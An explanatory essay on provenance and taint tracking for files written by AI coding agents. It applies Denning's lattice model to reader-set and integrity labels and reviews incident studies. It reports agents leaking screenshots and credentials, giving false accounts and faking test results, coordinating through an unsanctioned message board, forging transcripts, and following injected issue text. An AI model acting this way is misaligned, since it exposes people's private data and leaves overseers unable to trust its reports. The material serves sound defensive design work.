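# Provenance and taint tracking for files written by AI agents

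## What does it mean to track a file that an agent wrote?

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents as language models that call tools in a loop on a user's behalf. The tools are programs that do things like search a mailbox, open a document, fetch a web page or write a file. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to search recent emails for mentions of an event and save a summary of what happened to a text file. Tracking that file means recording which emails went into it, who may read them and whether a stranger could have written any of them. The record must also stay linked to the file so that people and programs can act on it later. Most of the ideas for doing this come from computer-security research of the 1970s, when researchers worried about programs moving top secret data into unclassified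 files.

### The agent's loop and the file it leaves behind

The model takes in text and puts out text, and never accesses the disk itself. Some of its output is a structured request to call a tool with particular arguments, and the harness, the software around the model, runs or refuses the call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which the harness passes the conversation so far to the model, the model requests a tool call, and the harness makes the call and appends the result to the conversation. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of a request.

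In their formal version of the loop, a tool takes its arguments and the current state of a datastore, and returns a result and a changed datastore. The result becomes part of the conversation, and the change stays in the datastore. Files need separate treatment because the harness can discard the conversation when a session ends, while the file remains on disk for a colleague, a backup job or a later agent to open. The discarded conversation may have held the only list of what the model had read.

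Suppose an agent working for Ana reads `notes.md`, a file of project notes that she and Ben are allowed to read and both trust. It also fetches a public web page, which anyone could have written, and then writes `summary.md`. Who should be able to read `summary.md`, and how far should the next agent trust it?

### Permissions, provenance, taint and flow control

Linux stores the permissions on `summary.md` in its inode, the file system's internal object for a file. *Overview of the Linux Virtual File System* (Gooch, 1999) explains that an inode is separate from the file's name and that several names can point to the same inode. The inode holds an owner, a group, permission bits, a size, timestamps and a count of names, but it has no field for the source of the contents.

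According to *INODE(7)* in the Linux Programmer's Manual, a new file's owner is the account under which the creating process runs, and its group comes from either that process or the parent directory. The owner, group and permissions of `notes.md` don't carry over to `summary.md`. If the agent runs under Ana's account and writes `summary.md` into a shared folder with read permission for everyone, the whole department can read a digest of notes that only Ana and Ben could open. Every permission check passes, because the agent had the right to read `notes.md` and to write to the folder.

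Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, complained that most access controls of her day governed immediate access to an object and ignored the paths that information could take afterwards. She separated the right to access information from the right to disseminate it, and held that a practical system needs to control both. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, note that encryption, another standard protection, also does not directly enforce a policy on information flows. A sandbox, which limits the files, programs and network addresses a process can reach, has the same gap. It determines whether the agent can access the data at all, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) puts it, and some other mechanism has to constrain how the agent uses that data.

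Provenance is a record of which sources, processes and steps produced a file. For `summary.md`, it would be a small graph linking the two inputs to the file through the tool calls and model queries. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of methods for recording agent runs, defines execution provenance as a graph of this kind, with typed links among the documents, outputs and events of a run. A plain log lists the events without the links. The survey also distinguishes what influenced a result from what supports it, since a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. Influence is what matters for tracking files. If something on the web page led the model to leave out a paragraph of Ana's notes, the page influenced `summary.md`, even if it supports nothing in the file.

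A label is metadata that specifies who may read a piece of data or how far to trust its origin. A taint is a label that marks data as influenced by a sensitive or untrusted source. It records much less detail than provenance does. A program can compute taints from a complete provenance graph by starting at each marked source and following the links forward, but it can't determine from the mark "untrusted" which web page influenced the data. Taints are useful because they take up only a few bytes and a program can check them before every tool call.

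Information-flow control limits where labelled data may go, as well as who may open the original. Provenance and taint don't enforce these limits by themselves. Data gets its label at a source, and the rules apply at a sink, an operation where the release or use of data matters. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses one such rule for tools that send data out, allowing a call if every recipient may read the data. If Ana's agent tries to post `summary.md` to a folder that her colleague Carla also reads, the harness has to check whether the file's label allows Carla to read it. To do that, the harness needs a method for working out the label.

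### The lattice model

Denning's model has few parts. There are objects that hold information (files, or variables in a program), processes that move it, a set of security classes, an operator that combines classes, and a relation that fixes which class may flow into which. Information flows from one object to another whenever the contents of the first affect the contents of the second, and copying is only the plainest case. Suppose a process computes something from objects $a_1$ to $a_n$ and stores it in $b$. Writing $\ell(a)$ for the class of an object $a$ and $\sqcup$ for the combining operator, the requirement is

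$$\ell(a_1) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell(a_n) \rightarrow \ell(b)$$

where the arrow means "may flow into". A system can meet the requirement in two ways. If the class of $b$ is fixed, as it would be for a shared drive with a set audience, the system checks the relation and refuses the write when it fails. If the class of $b$ varies with its contents, the system raises the class until the relation holds. A fresh file like `summary.md` is naturally of the variable kind.

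The classes form a lattice, which here means an ordered set in which any two elements have a least upper bound, called their join. Denning derives this structure from the need for consistent flow rules. The class of $a + b$ must be at or above the classes of both $a$ and $b$. Otherwise a program might be allowed to store $a + b$ where it may not store $a$, and it could get around the ban by setting $b$ to zero. The class of $a + b$ must also be the lowest one that meets this condition. If $a$ and $b$ may each flow into an object, a program can put both there and then combine them, so banning the combination would achieve nothing.

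The flow relation is also transitive, so a sequence of steps is secure if each step is. A harness can therefore check one tool call at a time without replaying the whole session.

For confidentiality, the useful label is a reader set, a list of everyone who may read the data. Fewer readers means a more restrictive label, so the join of two reader sets is their intersection. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, so only B and C may read anything derived from both. A can still open the first document but not the derived data, which may contain something from the second.

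The simplest integrity labels have two values, trusted and untrusted. Trusted data may flow into an untrusted object but not the reverse, so a single untrusted input makes the output untrusted. Costa and colleagues also describe a finer version in which the label lists everyone who could have written the data. The join of two such labels is their union, since each new input can only add possible authors.

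### The label of summary.md

Both rules apply at once, one to each half of the label.

| Data | Reader set | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request to the agent | everyone | trusted |
| `notes.md` | Ana, Ben | trusted |
| the web page | everyone | untrusted |
| `summary.md` | Ana, Ben | untrusted |

The propagation rule gives each output the labels of the inputs that influenced it, and it applies to the steps of the session in order. Costa and colleagues treat the user's request as public and trusted by default. This label is the bottom of the lattice, so joining it to another label leaves the other label unchanged. After the agent reads `notes.md`, the conversation carries the label (Ana and Ben, trusted). After it reads the web page, the label becomes (Ana and Ben, untrusted), because the page lowers the integrity but doesn't change the reader set.

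The model then produces a request to write the file. A language model mixes everything in its context, and in general nobody can tell which parts shaped a given sentence, so the request inherits the label of the whole conversation. Costa and colleagues' loop gives whatever the tool writes the join of three things: the label on the decision to make the call, the labels on its arguments, and the labels on any stored data that the tool reads. For `summary.md` that comes to

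$$(\{\text{Ana}, \text{Ben}\} \cap \text{everyone},\ \text{trusted} \sqcup \text{untrusted}) = (\{\text{Ana}, \text{Ben}\},\ \text{untrusted})$$

If the agent had fetched the page before reading the notes, the final label would be the same, because a join does not depend on order. The intermediate states would differ, however. In the original order, the agent sends the web request from a conversation that already contains Ana's private material. If it fetched the page first, a stranger's text could already be influencing it when it opened the notes.

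The label shows which sources could have influenced the file, whether or not they did. Kolluri and colleagues call the default rule a conservative over-approximation. If the model ignored the notes and `summary.md` contains only a train timetable from the web page, Carla still may not read it. This is called over-tainting, where labels spread to data that the source did not influence and block harmless work. The remedy is an authorised exception. Declassification removes a secrecy restriction, and endorsement raises the trust in data. Ana could declassify the timetable for Carla, which would leave its trust level unchanged. She could also check it against the railway's own site and endorse it, which would leave the secrecy restriction in place.

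The integrity label "untrusted" governs which actions the file may trigger, and it applies even if the web page is correct. The label also spreads to any agent that reads the file. If an agent reads `summary.md` next week, its conversation becomes untrusted too, even though that agent never visited the page.

### Explicit and implicit flow

The derivation covers content that ends up in the file. Information can also leave `notes.md` by another route. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, distinguish explicit from implicit flow. In an explicit flow, an operation transfers the content itself or something derived from it. A sentence of `notes.md` that reappears in `summary.md` is an explicit flow, and so is a paraphrase of it. In an implicit flow, the content decides whether some action happens and need not appear in the result. Their illustration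 takes one line, where x is either 0 or 1:

`y := 1; if x = 0 then y := 0`

No statement copies x into y, yet y always ends up equal to x. Even when x is 1 and the conditional part does not run, y reveals the value of x.

Agents can do this across sessions without any malicious intent. Suppose `notes.md` records whether a client has signed a contract. One session reads it and creates an empty file called `hold` if the client has not signed. A later session, which never opens `notes.md`, posts "go ahead" on a public page unless `hold` exists. If the client has signed, there is no `hold` file to carry a label, so the post goes out as ordinary public text. Anyone who reads the page and knows the routine can infer that the client has signed.

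Denning described the same problem in 1976 with two processes that share a variable. A rule that a process's class may only rise does not help, because the system discards the first process's class when that process ends, and the shared variable looks untouched. Her solution was to have the compiler find every object that a branch could write to, and raise the class of those objects whether or not the branch runs. This requires the program's text in advance, which is usually unavailable for an agent because, as Christodorescu and colleagues observe, an agent in effect composes new programs as it goes.

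Costa and colleagues therefore track only part of the implicit flow. A written file also takes on the label of the decision to write it, but the labels don't capture what a decision not to write reveals, or what an outsider can infer from the sequence of tool calls. They argue that closing this gap would more or less require forbidding every write to a public place after any read from a secret one. They guarantee only explicit secrecy, which rules out unwanted explicit flows but not implicit ones. For files like `summary.md`, this seems a reasonable compromise. A leaked paragraph usually reveals far more than a leaked yes or no, although yes-or-no leaks can add up over many sessions.

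### Where the label can sit

A harness could keep the label of `summary.md` in a database, but any program that opens the file without going through the harness won't get the label. The harness could instead store the label in an extended attribute, a name and value that the file system keeps beside the file's contents. The Linux manual page *xattr(7)* describes four namespaces for these attributes, each with different rules. Any process that may write to a file can change its `user` attributes, while only processes with an administrator's privileges can access `trusted` attributes. Some file systems don't support extended attributes, and a label stored in one can be lost when the file moves to another store.

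On ext4, a common Linux file system, all of a file's attributes must fit in one block of at most 4,096 bytes. That is enough for two names and an integrity value, but far too little for the full provenance graph of a long session. The choice of namespace matters more than the size limit, because an agent that runs under Ana's account can write to `summary.md` and can therefore also erase a label that the harness put in the `user` namespace.

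## What goes wrong when agents' files are not tracked?

An unlabelled `summary.md` can expose Ana's notes in a shared folder. If the model copied an instruction from the web page into the file, a later agent may follow that instruction as though Ana had written it. If the agent damaged another file while working, Ana may never find out which session did it or why. A reader set would guard against the leak, an integrity label would guard against the planted instruction, and a provenance record would let Ana trace the damage. There are public cases of all three harms, and many of them involved no attacker.

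### What users have reported

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* as the first systematic study of how coding agents misuse their access to files. ("YOLO mode" means letting an agent run every command without asking.) They collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, excluding duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of these, 205 are GitHub issues, where users publicly report faults to a program's developers. The rest come from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the National Vulnerability Database (11). The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61).

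The researchers classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents (confirmed harm), 49 as exploits (a demonstrated attack path) and 83 as weaknesses (flaws without demonstrated impact). They developed categories of impact and cause from 100 reports they read by hand, and an agent then applied these categories to all 290. They compared the agent's output with their own for those 100, reviewed the rest by hand and refined the definitions as they went. The impact figures cover only the 207 incidents and exploits, and each row below leaves out reports in which the relevant fact is unknown.

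| Question | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | wrote wrongly to files 44%, deleted 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| How did it react? | carried on as if nothing had gone wrong 68%, recognised the harm and apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When did the user notice? | immediately 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| Could the user recover? | easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, partly or not at all 40% |

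At most about 35 reports involve leaks, and the paper's examples of leaked data are all credentials, such as keys for online services. Backups can help with the other harms, such as deleted files, but not with leaks, because anyone who has seen a password still knows it.

These figures describe what people reported, which may differ a lot from what agents did. People who file GitHub issues have already noticed a problem, and a missing home directory is easier to notice than a leaked password, which still works and leaves no visible change in the file that held it. The way the cases were collected therefore partly explains why 83% of users noticed at once, and the 17% probably understates leaks. Security researchers supplied the cases in which the user never noticed, typically silent thefts of credentials. Because researchers look for leaks, their reports raise the share of leaks, but nobody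 knows by how much.

The collection also doesn't give a failure rate, because it doesn't count the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Claude Code may have more reports than Codex only because it has more users, or because its users are more likely to file issues on GitHub.

GitGuardian, a company that scans code for leaked credentials, reportedly found that AI-assisted changes to public code in 2025 leaked credentials at about twice the rate of changes by human developers. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes the finding. It doesn't establish that the assistants caused the extra leaks, because people who use them may work on different kinds of projects or check their changes less carefully.

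### Screenshots in public repositories

*PixelLeak*, published by the security company Glow on 29 September 2026, describes a much larger leak of internal documents. Coding agents had put more than 13,000 internal images in over 900 public repositories on GitHub, the service where many companies store and review their code. The images came from over 300 organisations. TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* gives the exact number as 343.

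Developers had asked the agents for routine visual changes, such as a fix to a page's layout, and reviewers needed to see screenshots from before and after. GitHub let people attach images to a proposed change in a web browser, but not from the command line, where agents work. Some agents got round this by putting the images in a new public repository and linking to them. In 93% of the cases, the images were in a repository that an employee had created under their own username, where an audit of the company's GitHub organisation would not find them.

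Glow reproduced the behaviour in its lab with Claude Code and the Opus 5 model, on a small Minesweeper project. The agent wrote in its reasoning that GitHub fetches images anonymously, so an image in the private repository would appear broken to reviewers. The agent also had to keep the screenshots out of the project. It created a second, public repository, which satisfied both conditions. In the reasoning that Glow quotes, the agent considers whether the reviewers could see the images but not who else could.

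At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, an agent checked a fix to an internal billing screen and published screenshots containing a utility company's billing records. The agent ran on the developer's laptop and posted to the developer's personal account, so the manufacturer's security team didn't notice. The images were still online when Glow got in touch. Screenshots from a financial services firm included a withdrawal screen for a named institutional client. About a third of the affected organisations had developers running gitshot, a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code review. At several large organisations, the agent had found the tool on its own.

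None of this required an attacker, because the agent already had the permissions of a developer who could read the private project and create public repositories in a personal account. The request came from the developer and the code from the company, so everything in the conversation was trusted and integrity labels would not have helped.

A check on reader sets would have caught the upload. Let $D$ be the set of people who may read the private repository. Once the agent has read the code, its conversation carries the reader set $D$, and so does any screenshot it then takes of the running program. The audience of a public repository is everyone. The rule allows a write only if the whole audience is in the file's reader set, and

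$$\text{everyone} \not\subseteq D$$

so the harness refuses. It doesn't need to examine the picture. That is useful because, as Glow warns, scanners that look for leaked secrets read text and not pixels.

The billing screen needs a stricter label. If only a set $B$ of staff may see the customer's records, the screenshot's reader set is $D \cap B$. The harness should then not attach it even to the private repository, unless everyone in $D$ is also in $B$. To do this, the harness must get the billing data's label when the screenshot tool captures the data, which is much harder than giving the repository a single label.

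Glow, which sells security software, has not disclosed how it found or counted the images, or whether any outsider downloaded them, as Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026) points out. The same article reports that GitHub added image attachments to its command-line tool on 1 September 2026. This removes the obstacle that led to these uploads for companies on GitHub's cloud service, but not for those that run GitHub on their own servers.

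According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026), Glow recommends stopping agents from working unattended and letting the security team control that setting. This may help, but it relies on people reading the approval requests. Zhong and colleagues list automatic approval as a cause in 80 of their 290 reports, often because users faced hundreds of requests in a session.

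Another option is to rely on the model to recognise the audience. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), the two countries' AI safety institutes, designed a joint test of whether agents notice sensitive data and distinguish internal from external audiences. They agreed on the criteria but built separate environments to see whether the environment affected the findings. Even a model that did well on such a test could fail occasionally, and an agent that handles thousands of files has many chances to fail. A reader-set check gives the same result every time for the same labels, but that result can be wrong if the labels are wrong.

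Another leak occurred even though the agent recorded its source. *When your AI agent publishes internal data*, by the security researcher Olejnik, describes an agent that posted an assessment on his public platform for AI-written analysis. The agent had apparently drawn on an internal threat-intelligence service at a cybersecurity firm, and it cited that service correctly in the post. But it had no rule against publishing material from that source.

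### Credentials in files and conversations

Private data can also leave the company when an agent merely reads a file. In a case described in TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, a quality-assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to examine some proposed changes. The project's instructions directed it to an access token in a configuration file that also held production passwords and credentials for a human-resources system and a business-intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks and sent the contents to an external AI service each time. NordLayer, a security company, found the leak with its monitoring product. The assistant eventually acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the credentials.

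If the model runs on another company's servers, the harness discloses to that company every tool result it passes to the model. The query to the model is therefore a sink, and the harness should check whether the provider may receive the data. Suppose one file holds both the access token, which the provider may see, and the production passwords, which it may not. A label on the whole file must be as strict as its most restricted content requires, so the harness would refuse to send any of the file and the engineer's task would fail. Storing the two in separate files would solve this, since each file could have its own reader set.

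When the assistant found a fresh copy of the project without the configuration file, it read all of the computer's environment variables instead and exposed more passwords. Banning access to the configuration file would not have prevented this. NordLayer also found an employee whose assistant couldn't reach internal documentation through the company's approved connection. The employee asked whether a new access token would give it another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it did.

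The harness itself sometimes writes the file that leaks. When a developer approves a command in Claude Code and chooses not to be asked again, the harness saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file in the project folder. According to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*, the security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of this file, with 2,539 secrets across 1,994 repositories. Claude had co-authored the commit (a saved set of changes) that altered the file in 539 of the 1,105 repositories with real secrets. Scanners often miss these secrets because a password typed into a command looks like an ordinary word. A harness that labels a password when it first handles it could carry the label over to the settings file.

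Whole applications can leak in the same way. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible assets built with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, which let people create software without programming skills. About 5,000 of the assets contained sensitive corporate data.

### Stored text that later agents follow

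A prompt injection is text that a model should treat as data but follows as an instruction. It was a cause in 21 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. In those cases, the text was in project files, GitHub issues or web pages. The consequences included leaked secrets and lasting access to the user's machine. Stored files make the attack easier because an attacker can leave the text in one and wait for an agent to open it. An agent can also copy the text into notes that it reads in later sessions.

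The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that researchers at the security firm Noma Labs posted a politely worded issue on GitHub, where GitHub's own AI agent read it. The agent then read a private repository and posted the contents in public. In the lattice model, reading the issue made the conversation untrusted, and reading the private repository narrowed the conversation's reader set to the people with access to that repository. A public reply goes to everyone, so the reader-set check that would have stopped the screenshots would have stopped this reply too.

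Noma Labs says no change to the code can fix the flaw. That may be right about the model's tendency to follow such text, but a reader-set check doesn't depend on the model resisting it. However, the check would stop an agent that has read private code from answering any public issue in that session, even with a harmless reply, and answering issues may be much of what its owner wants it to do.

Harmful stored text can come from an organization's own agents. At one software vendor in Glow's report, agents began publishing screenshots in early July 2026. Within a week, more than a dozen had saved the workaround as a skill, a file of instructions that agents reuse on later tasks. They used it to upload over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some showing features that were weeks or months from release. An integrity label would still have marked the skill as trusted if the agents that wrote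 it had read only trusted material, so the reader-set check has to apply to each upload, whatever instructions led to it.

### Changes without a known cause

Users often ask the agent what happened, and the answers are unreliable. In one report in the study by Zhong and colleagues, the agent erased a file and immediately afterward claimed that there had been no problems. Other agents faked test results or made up recovery steps. Approval requests are little better as a record, because they show the command but not its effects on files. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a routine build command that runs a script hidden in a malicious component. The script reads the user's login key and changes their settings, but the user sees only a request to build the project.

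Git, the version-control program many developers would use to find out what changed, tracks only selected files inside one repository. It skips files on the project's ignore list, which often include the sensitive ones, and keeps its history in an ordinary directory that the agent can delete or overwrite. The study found harm outside the project directory in 42% of cases, and Git could not have recorded that damage. Even when Git records a change, the commit doesn't list the emails or web pages the agent read before making it.

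Without that list, the cause is harder to work out. In 38 reports, the model ignored an instruction from the user. In 28 reports, some of which may overlap with these, the harness had dropped the instruction while shortening a long conversation, so the model could no longer see it. The damaged file can look the same either way, but the remedies differ, because a better model might follow an instruction it can see but can't follow one that has been dropped. To tell which happened, an investigator needs a record of what the conversation contained when the model requested the call.

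### A message board between isolated agents

Agents can also use shared storage to communicate with each other. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI put many agents through cybersecurity tests and intended each to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examines how the agents instead used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to the summary in Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 eventually took part in the attack.

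The messages, which no outsider had planted, affected what individual agents did. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes an agent that tried to delay and then attempted an experiment that would make it fail its own task, apparently because the other agents had persuaded it.

Separate rules for each agent don't cover what two agents can do together. Suppose one agent may read payroll data but has no network access, and another has network access but may not read payroll data. If they share a cache folder, the first can save the figures there and the second can send them out, without either breaking its own rules. With labels, the saved file would carry the reader set of the payroll data, and the second agent's conversation would take on that reader set when the agent opened the file. The harness would then refuse the outgoing call. Only yes-or-no signals, like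 the one in the unsigned contract example, would still get through.

Reconstructing the exchanges afterwards was hard. The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and, as Mother Jones reports, relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They considered manual analysis infeasible in the time available. They didn't notice the model lying to them, but weren't confident that they would have. A provenance record could have shown which agent wrote each message and which agents read it without a model's interpretation, but it would not have explained why an agent acted on what it read. A harness that labels only its own tools would probably have missed a board nobody had planned, so the record would have had to come from the storage service or the operating system.

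## What do agent sandboxes restrict, and what do they record?

Coding harnesses limit which files an agent can touch. Zhong and colleagues sort these limits into three types of guardrail: path rules on the harness's own file tools, filters on shell commands, and sandboxes that the operating system enforces. All three restrict actions by path or command, regardless of what the agent has read. Harnesses also record some of an agent's work, mostly so that users can resume a session or undo a mistake, but these records contain little information about where a file's content came from.

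### The three guardrails

A harness usually gives the model a few built-in tools for reading, writing and searching files, plus a shell tool that runs any command the model writes. Because the harness implements the built-in tools itself, it can check the path in each call against its rules and allow the call, deny it or ask the user. These rules don't apply to the shell. If a rule stops the built-in tool from reading a password file, the model can request a shell command that prints the same file. This gap contributed to 77 of the 290 reports of misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected.

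A harness can try to close the gap with filters, which compare the text of each shell command with a list of patterns. A filter might allow commands that list a folder but require approval for commands that delete one. However, the text of a command doesn't reliably show its effect. There are many ways to delete a file, and a routine build command can do almost anything, depending on the scripts it runs. Filters also work poorly with the kinds of commands models write. When a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, it wrote a script with its own error handling and offered to stop asking about that type of edit. Accepting would have approved similar edits to any file, but a rule for the exact script would probably never have matched again.

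A sandbox avoids this problem because the operating system applies the limits to the running process and any scripts or programs it starts. Landlock, a Linux feature, lets a process permanently give up access rights. Bubblewrap, a Linux program, builds a restricted view of the file system before a command starts. Docker does the same for a container, a packaged environment with its own files. Seatbelt is the sandboxing framework built into macOS.

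The drawback, at least for the Linux tools, is that someone has to choose the paths in advance. Changing the paths requires a new container in Docker or a new sandbox in Bubblewrap, and relaxing a Landlock policy requires restarting the process. When a build or test needs a file outside the sandbox, it fails, and many harnesses then offer to rerun it without the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off.

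### Five harnesses compared

The table shows the defaults that Zhong and colleagues found in product documentation in March and April 2026. "Project" means the folder in which the user starts the agent.

| Harness | File tools inside the project | File tools outside it | Default rules for shell commands | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | ask before writing | ask | about 150 | optional, Bubblewrap |
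| Codex CLI | allow | ask before reading, deny writing | 120 | on, Landlock |
| Gemini CLI | ask before writing | deny | 75 | optional, Docker |
| Cursor | allow | allow | none | on, Landlock |
| Copilot in VS Code | ask before writing | deny | 122 | optional, Bubblewrap |

Codex and Cursor turned the sandbox on by default but could run a blocked command outside it. Users' options for protecting particular files also varied. Claude Code accepted rules for individual paths, Gemini CLI accepted them only for whole tools, and Cursor had a best-effort blocklist. Codex and Copilot had no custom rules for their file tools. Any of these defaults may have changed since that spring.

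In Anthropic's more recent documentation for Claude Code, which covers changes up to at least version 2.1.285, the sandbox is still off by default. If a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the user has set it to exit. With the sandbox on, shell commands can write to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added. They can read almost the whole computer. That includes credential files, because the sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to block.

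Sandboxed commands still cannot edit some files inside the writable directories, including Claude Code's settings, its skills and hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically), shell startup files, editor configuration and parts of Git's directory. A command that could edit these files could grant itself permissions, or plant a program that Claude Code later runs outside the sandbox. An agent can also get its code run outside the sandbox if the user has excluded a command that runs a script from the working directory, because the agent can write that script from inside the sandbox.

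A list of protected paths protects only the files its designers know to be dangerous. An integrity label would mark the new script as untrusted, whatever its name. But the program that runs the script would have to check the label, and an ordinary interpreter doesn't.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The built-in file tools run outside it, as do hooks and the local servers that connect the agent to other services. Blocking sandboxed commands from reading a directory therefore does not block the built-in Read tool, which follows separate permission rules. To put everything behind one boundary, the user has to run Claude Code itself in a container, a virtual machine or a similar enclosure. Anthropic warns that even then, any setup with network access can leak data the agent can read.

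### Tests of the command-line tools

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for counterparts in coding agents to 116 operating-system mechanisms from standard textbooks, and found none for 65 of them. Of the 12 file mechanisms, 9 were missing, including file permissions for the agent itself, a restricted view of the file system, and a way to recover from half-finished writes.

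"Missing" means missing inside the agent. The computer's file permissions still apply, but they give the agent the same access as the user. The researchers based most verdicts on their reading of documentation and design. They tested 25 of the 116 mechanisms, and the tests changed two verdicts from missing to present but weakly protected.

The researchers ran Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0 in fresh containers with no route to the internet, and connected all three to the same model. In some runs, a script issued the tool calls instead of the model, which showed whether the harness would block an action regardless of what a model chose to do. In other runs, the model made its own decisions, and the researchers repeated each of these runs five times.

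In tests of bypass mode, where the harness doesn't ask for approval, Gemini CLI's file tool still refused to write outside the project, while the file tools of Claude Code and Codex CLI allowed it. In all three, a shell command could write to the same path. When a real model ran Gemini CLI, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused.

If a harness attached labels only in its file tool, a file that the agent wrote through the shell would have no label. This could happen even if the agent wasn't trying to evade labeling, since it often uses the shell because the shell can do more than the file tool.

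The harnesses are at their weakest in bypass mode. In the stricter modes, Codex CLI used a kernel sandbox and Claude Code asked for approval. Five runs are also too few to estimate a rate. Li and colleagues note that the 95% confidence interval for a result of five out of five goes down to 57%.

### Path rules and information flow

Although path rules ignore content, they can enforce a flow policy in a crude way. Let $R$ be the set of files that a sandboxed agent can read, and $W$ the set of places where it can write. The agent might copy anything in $R$ to anywhere in $W$. If it has no other way to send data out, the sandbox prevents leaks whenever

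$$\text{audience}(w) \subseteq \text{readers}(r) \quad \text{for every } r \in R \text{ and } w \in W$$

Suppose Ana's agent can read only `notes.md` and public files, and can write only to a folder that she and Ben share. Then the condition holds, so nobody needs to track anything. If the agent can read the whole computer, as sandboxed commands in Claude Code can by default, $R$ also includes files that Ben isn't allowed to see. The condition then fails for the shared folder, even if the agent never opens those files.

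Ana could run a separate sandbox for each audience. This is simple and strong, but the agent could no longer read her private calendar while preparing something for Ben, even to check a date. A label would allow the agent to read the calendar, because the label depends on what the agent read during the session, though Ana would have to declassify the date.

One Claude Code feature, credential masking, comes closer to following content. When a user masks a credential, sandboxed commands get a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox substitutes the real value in requests to hosts the user has approved for that credential. If a command copies the placeholder into a log or a public file, the credential doesn't leak. The list of approved hosts works much like a reader set, and it continues to apply wherever the placeholder is copied.

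Masking only works if the user lists each credential and the proxy can decrypt the traffic. On macOS, Claude Code blocks a masked file instead of supplying a placeholder. Masking does not cover the built-in file tools. It also wouldn't work for `notes.md`, because a model can't summarise a file if it sees only a placeholder.

### Transcripts, checkpoints and authorship

The inode of `summary.md` doesn't show whether Ana or her agent wrote the file, because, as Li and colleagues point out, the agent has no identity of its own.

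The session transcript contains much more, because it includes the conversation and thus much of what the model read before requesting a write. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI all save one so that the user can resume a session later. In one test, web content the agent had fetched was still in the transcript after the task in all 15 runs. A transcript could therefore help Ana find the web page that a sentence in `summary.md` came from.

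The transcript is less useful for shell commands because it contains a command's text and output, but not a list of the files the command opened. If a script reads `notes.md` and writes `summary.md` without printing anything, the transcript may contain only the script's name.

The transcript is also open to tampering. In bypass mode, the agents in Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts. Gemini CLI blocked the attempt only because of an unrelated filter on shell syntax. When the researchers resumed a session with a forged record in the right format, each of the three harnesses loaded it as a user message in all eight of its runs. The forgery requires write access to the user's files, which the agent normally has. If text on a web page has misled an agent, its transcript is weak evidence of what happened. Li and colleagues call for an append-only log outside the agent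 that links each action to the input that caused it.

They found a similar weakness in messages between agents. When a sub-agent (a helper that another agent starts) finishes its work, the harness gives its report to the parent with a label naming the sender. A sub-agent in Codex CLI could write a false sender line that looked exactly like the real one. Claude Code rewrote the false line, and Gemini CLI wrapped the report in a format that kept it separate. A provenance label written as ordinary text alongside the content is therefore only as trustworthy as whoever wrote the content.

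A transcript can itself leak information. Text that an agent saves in a notes file also goes into the transcript and stays there after the notes file is deleted. If the agent reads `notes.md`, the transcript should be limited to the same readers as the notes, but none of these harnesses was found to track where fetched content or saved notes came from.

Checkpoints are copies of earlier states that let a user undo changes. According to Li and colleagues, Claude Code's checkpoints restore code and conversation, but they don't undo changes made through the shell, most edits by sub-agents, or edits to files reached through symbolic links. Gemini CLI also has checkpoints, but the researchers found none in Codex CLI. Like a Git commit, a checkpoint can show that `summary.md` changed and what it contained before, but not which sources led to the change.

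Git commits can name an agent as co-author, as many of the commits with leaked Claude Code settings did. This records who wrote the lines, which may affect how carefully a reviewer checks them, but not where the data came from. An agent can write a harmless script using only public documentation, and a person can paste a customer's records into a file. The commit for `summary.md` would name the same co-author whether the file contained Ana's notes or a train timetable, even though the two have different reader sets.

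### How YoloFS works

YoloFS, a file system for agents by Zhong and colleagues, puts the controls below the harness. It has a Linux kernel file system, which sits on top of the user's existing one, and a command-line program for the user and the agent. Each agent command runs with YoloFS as its entire file system, so the same rules apply to every file operation, however the command is worded.

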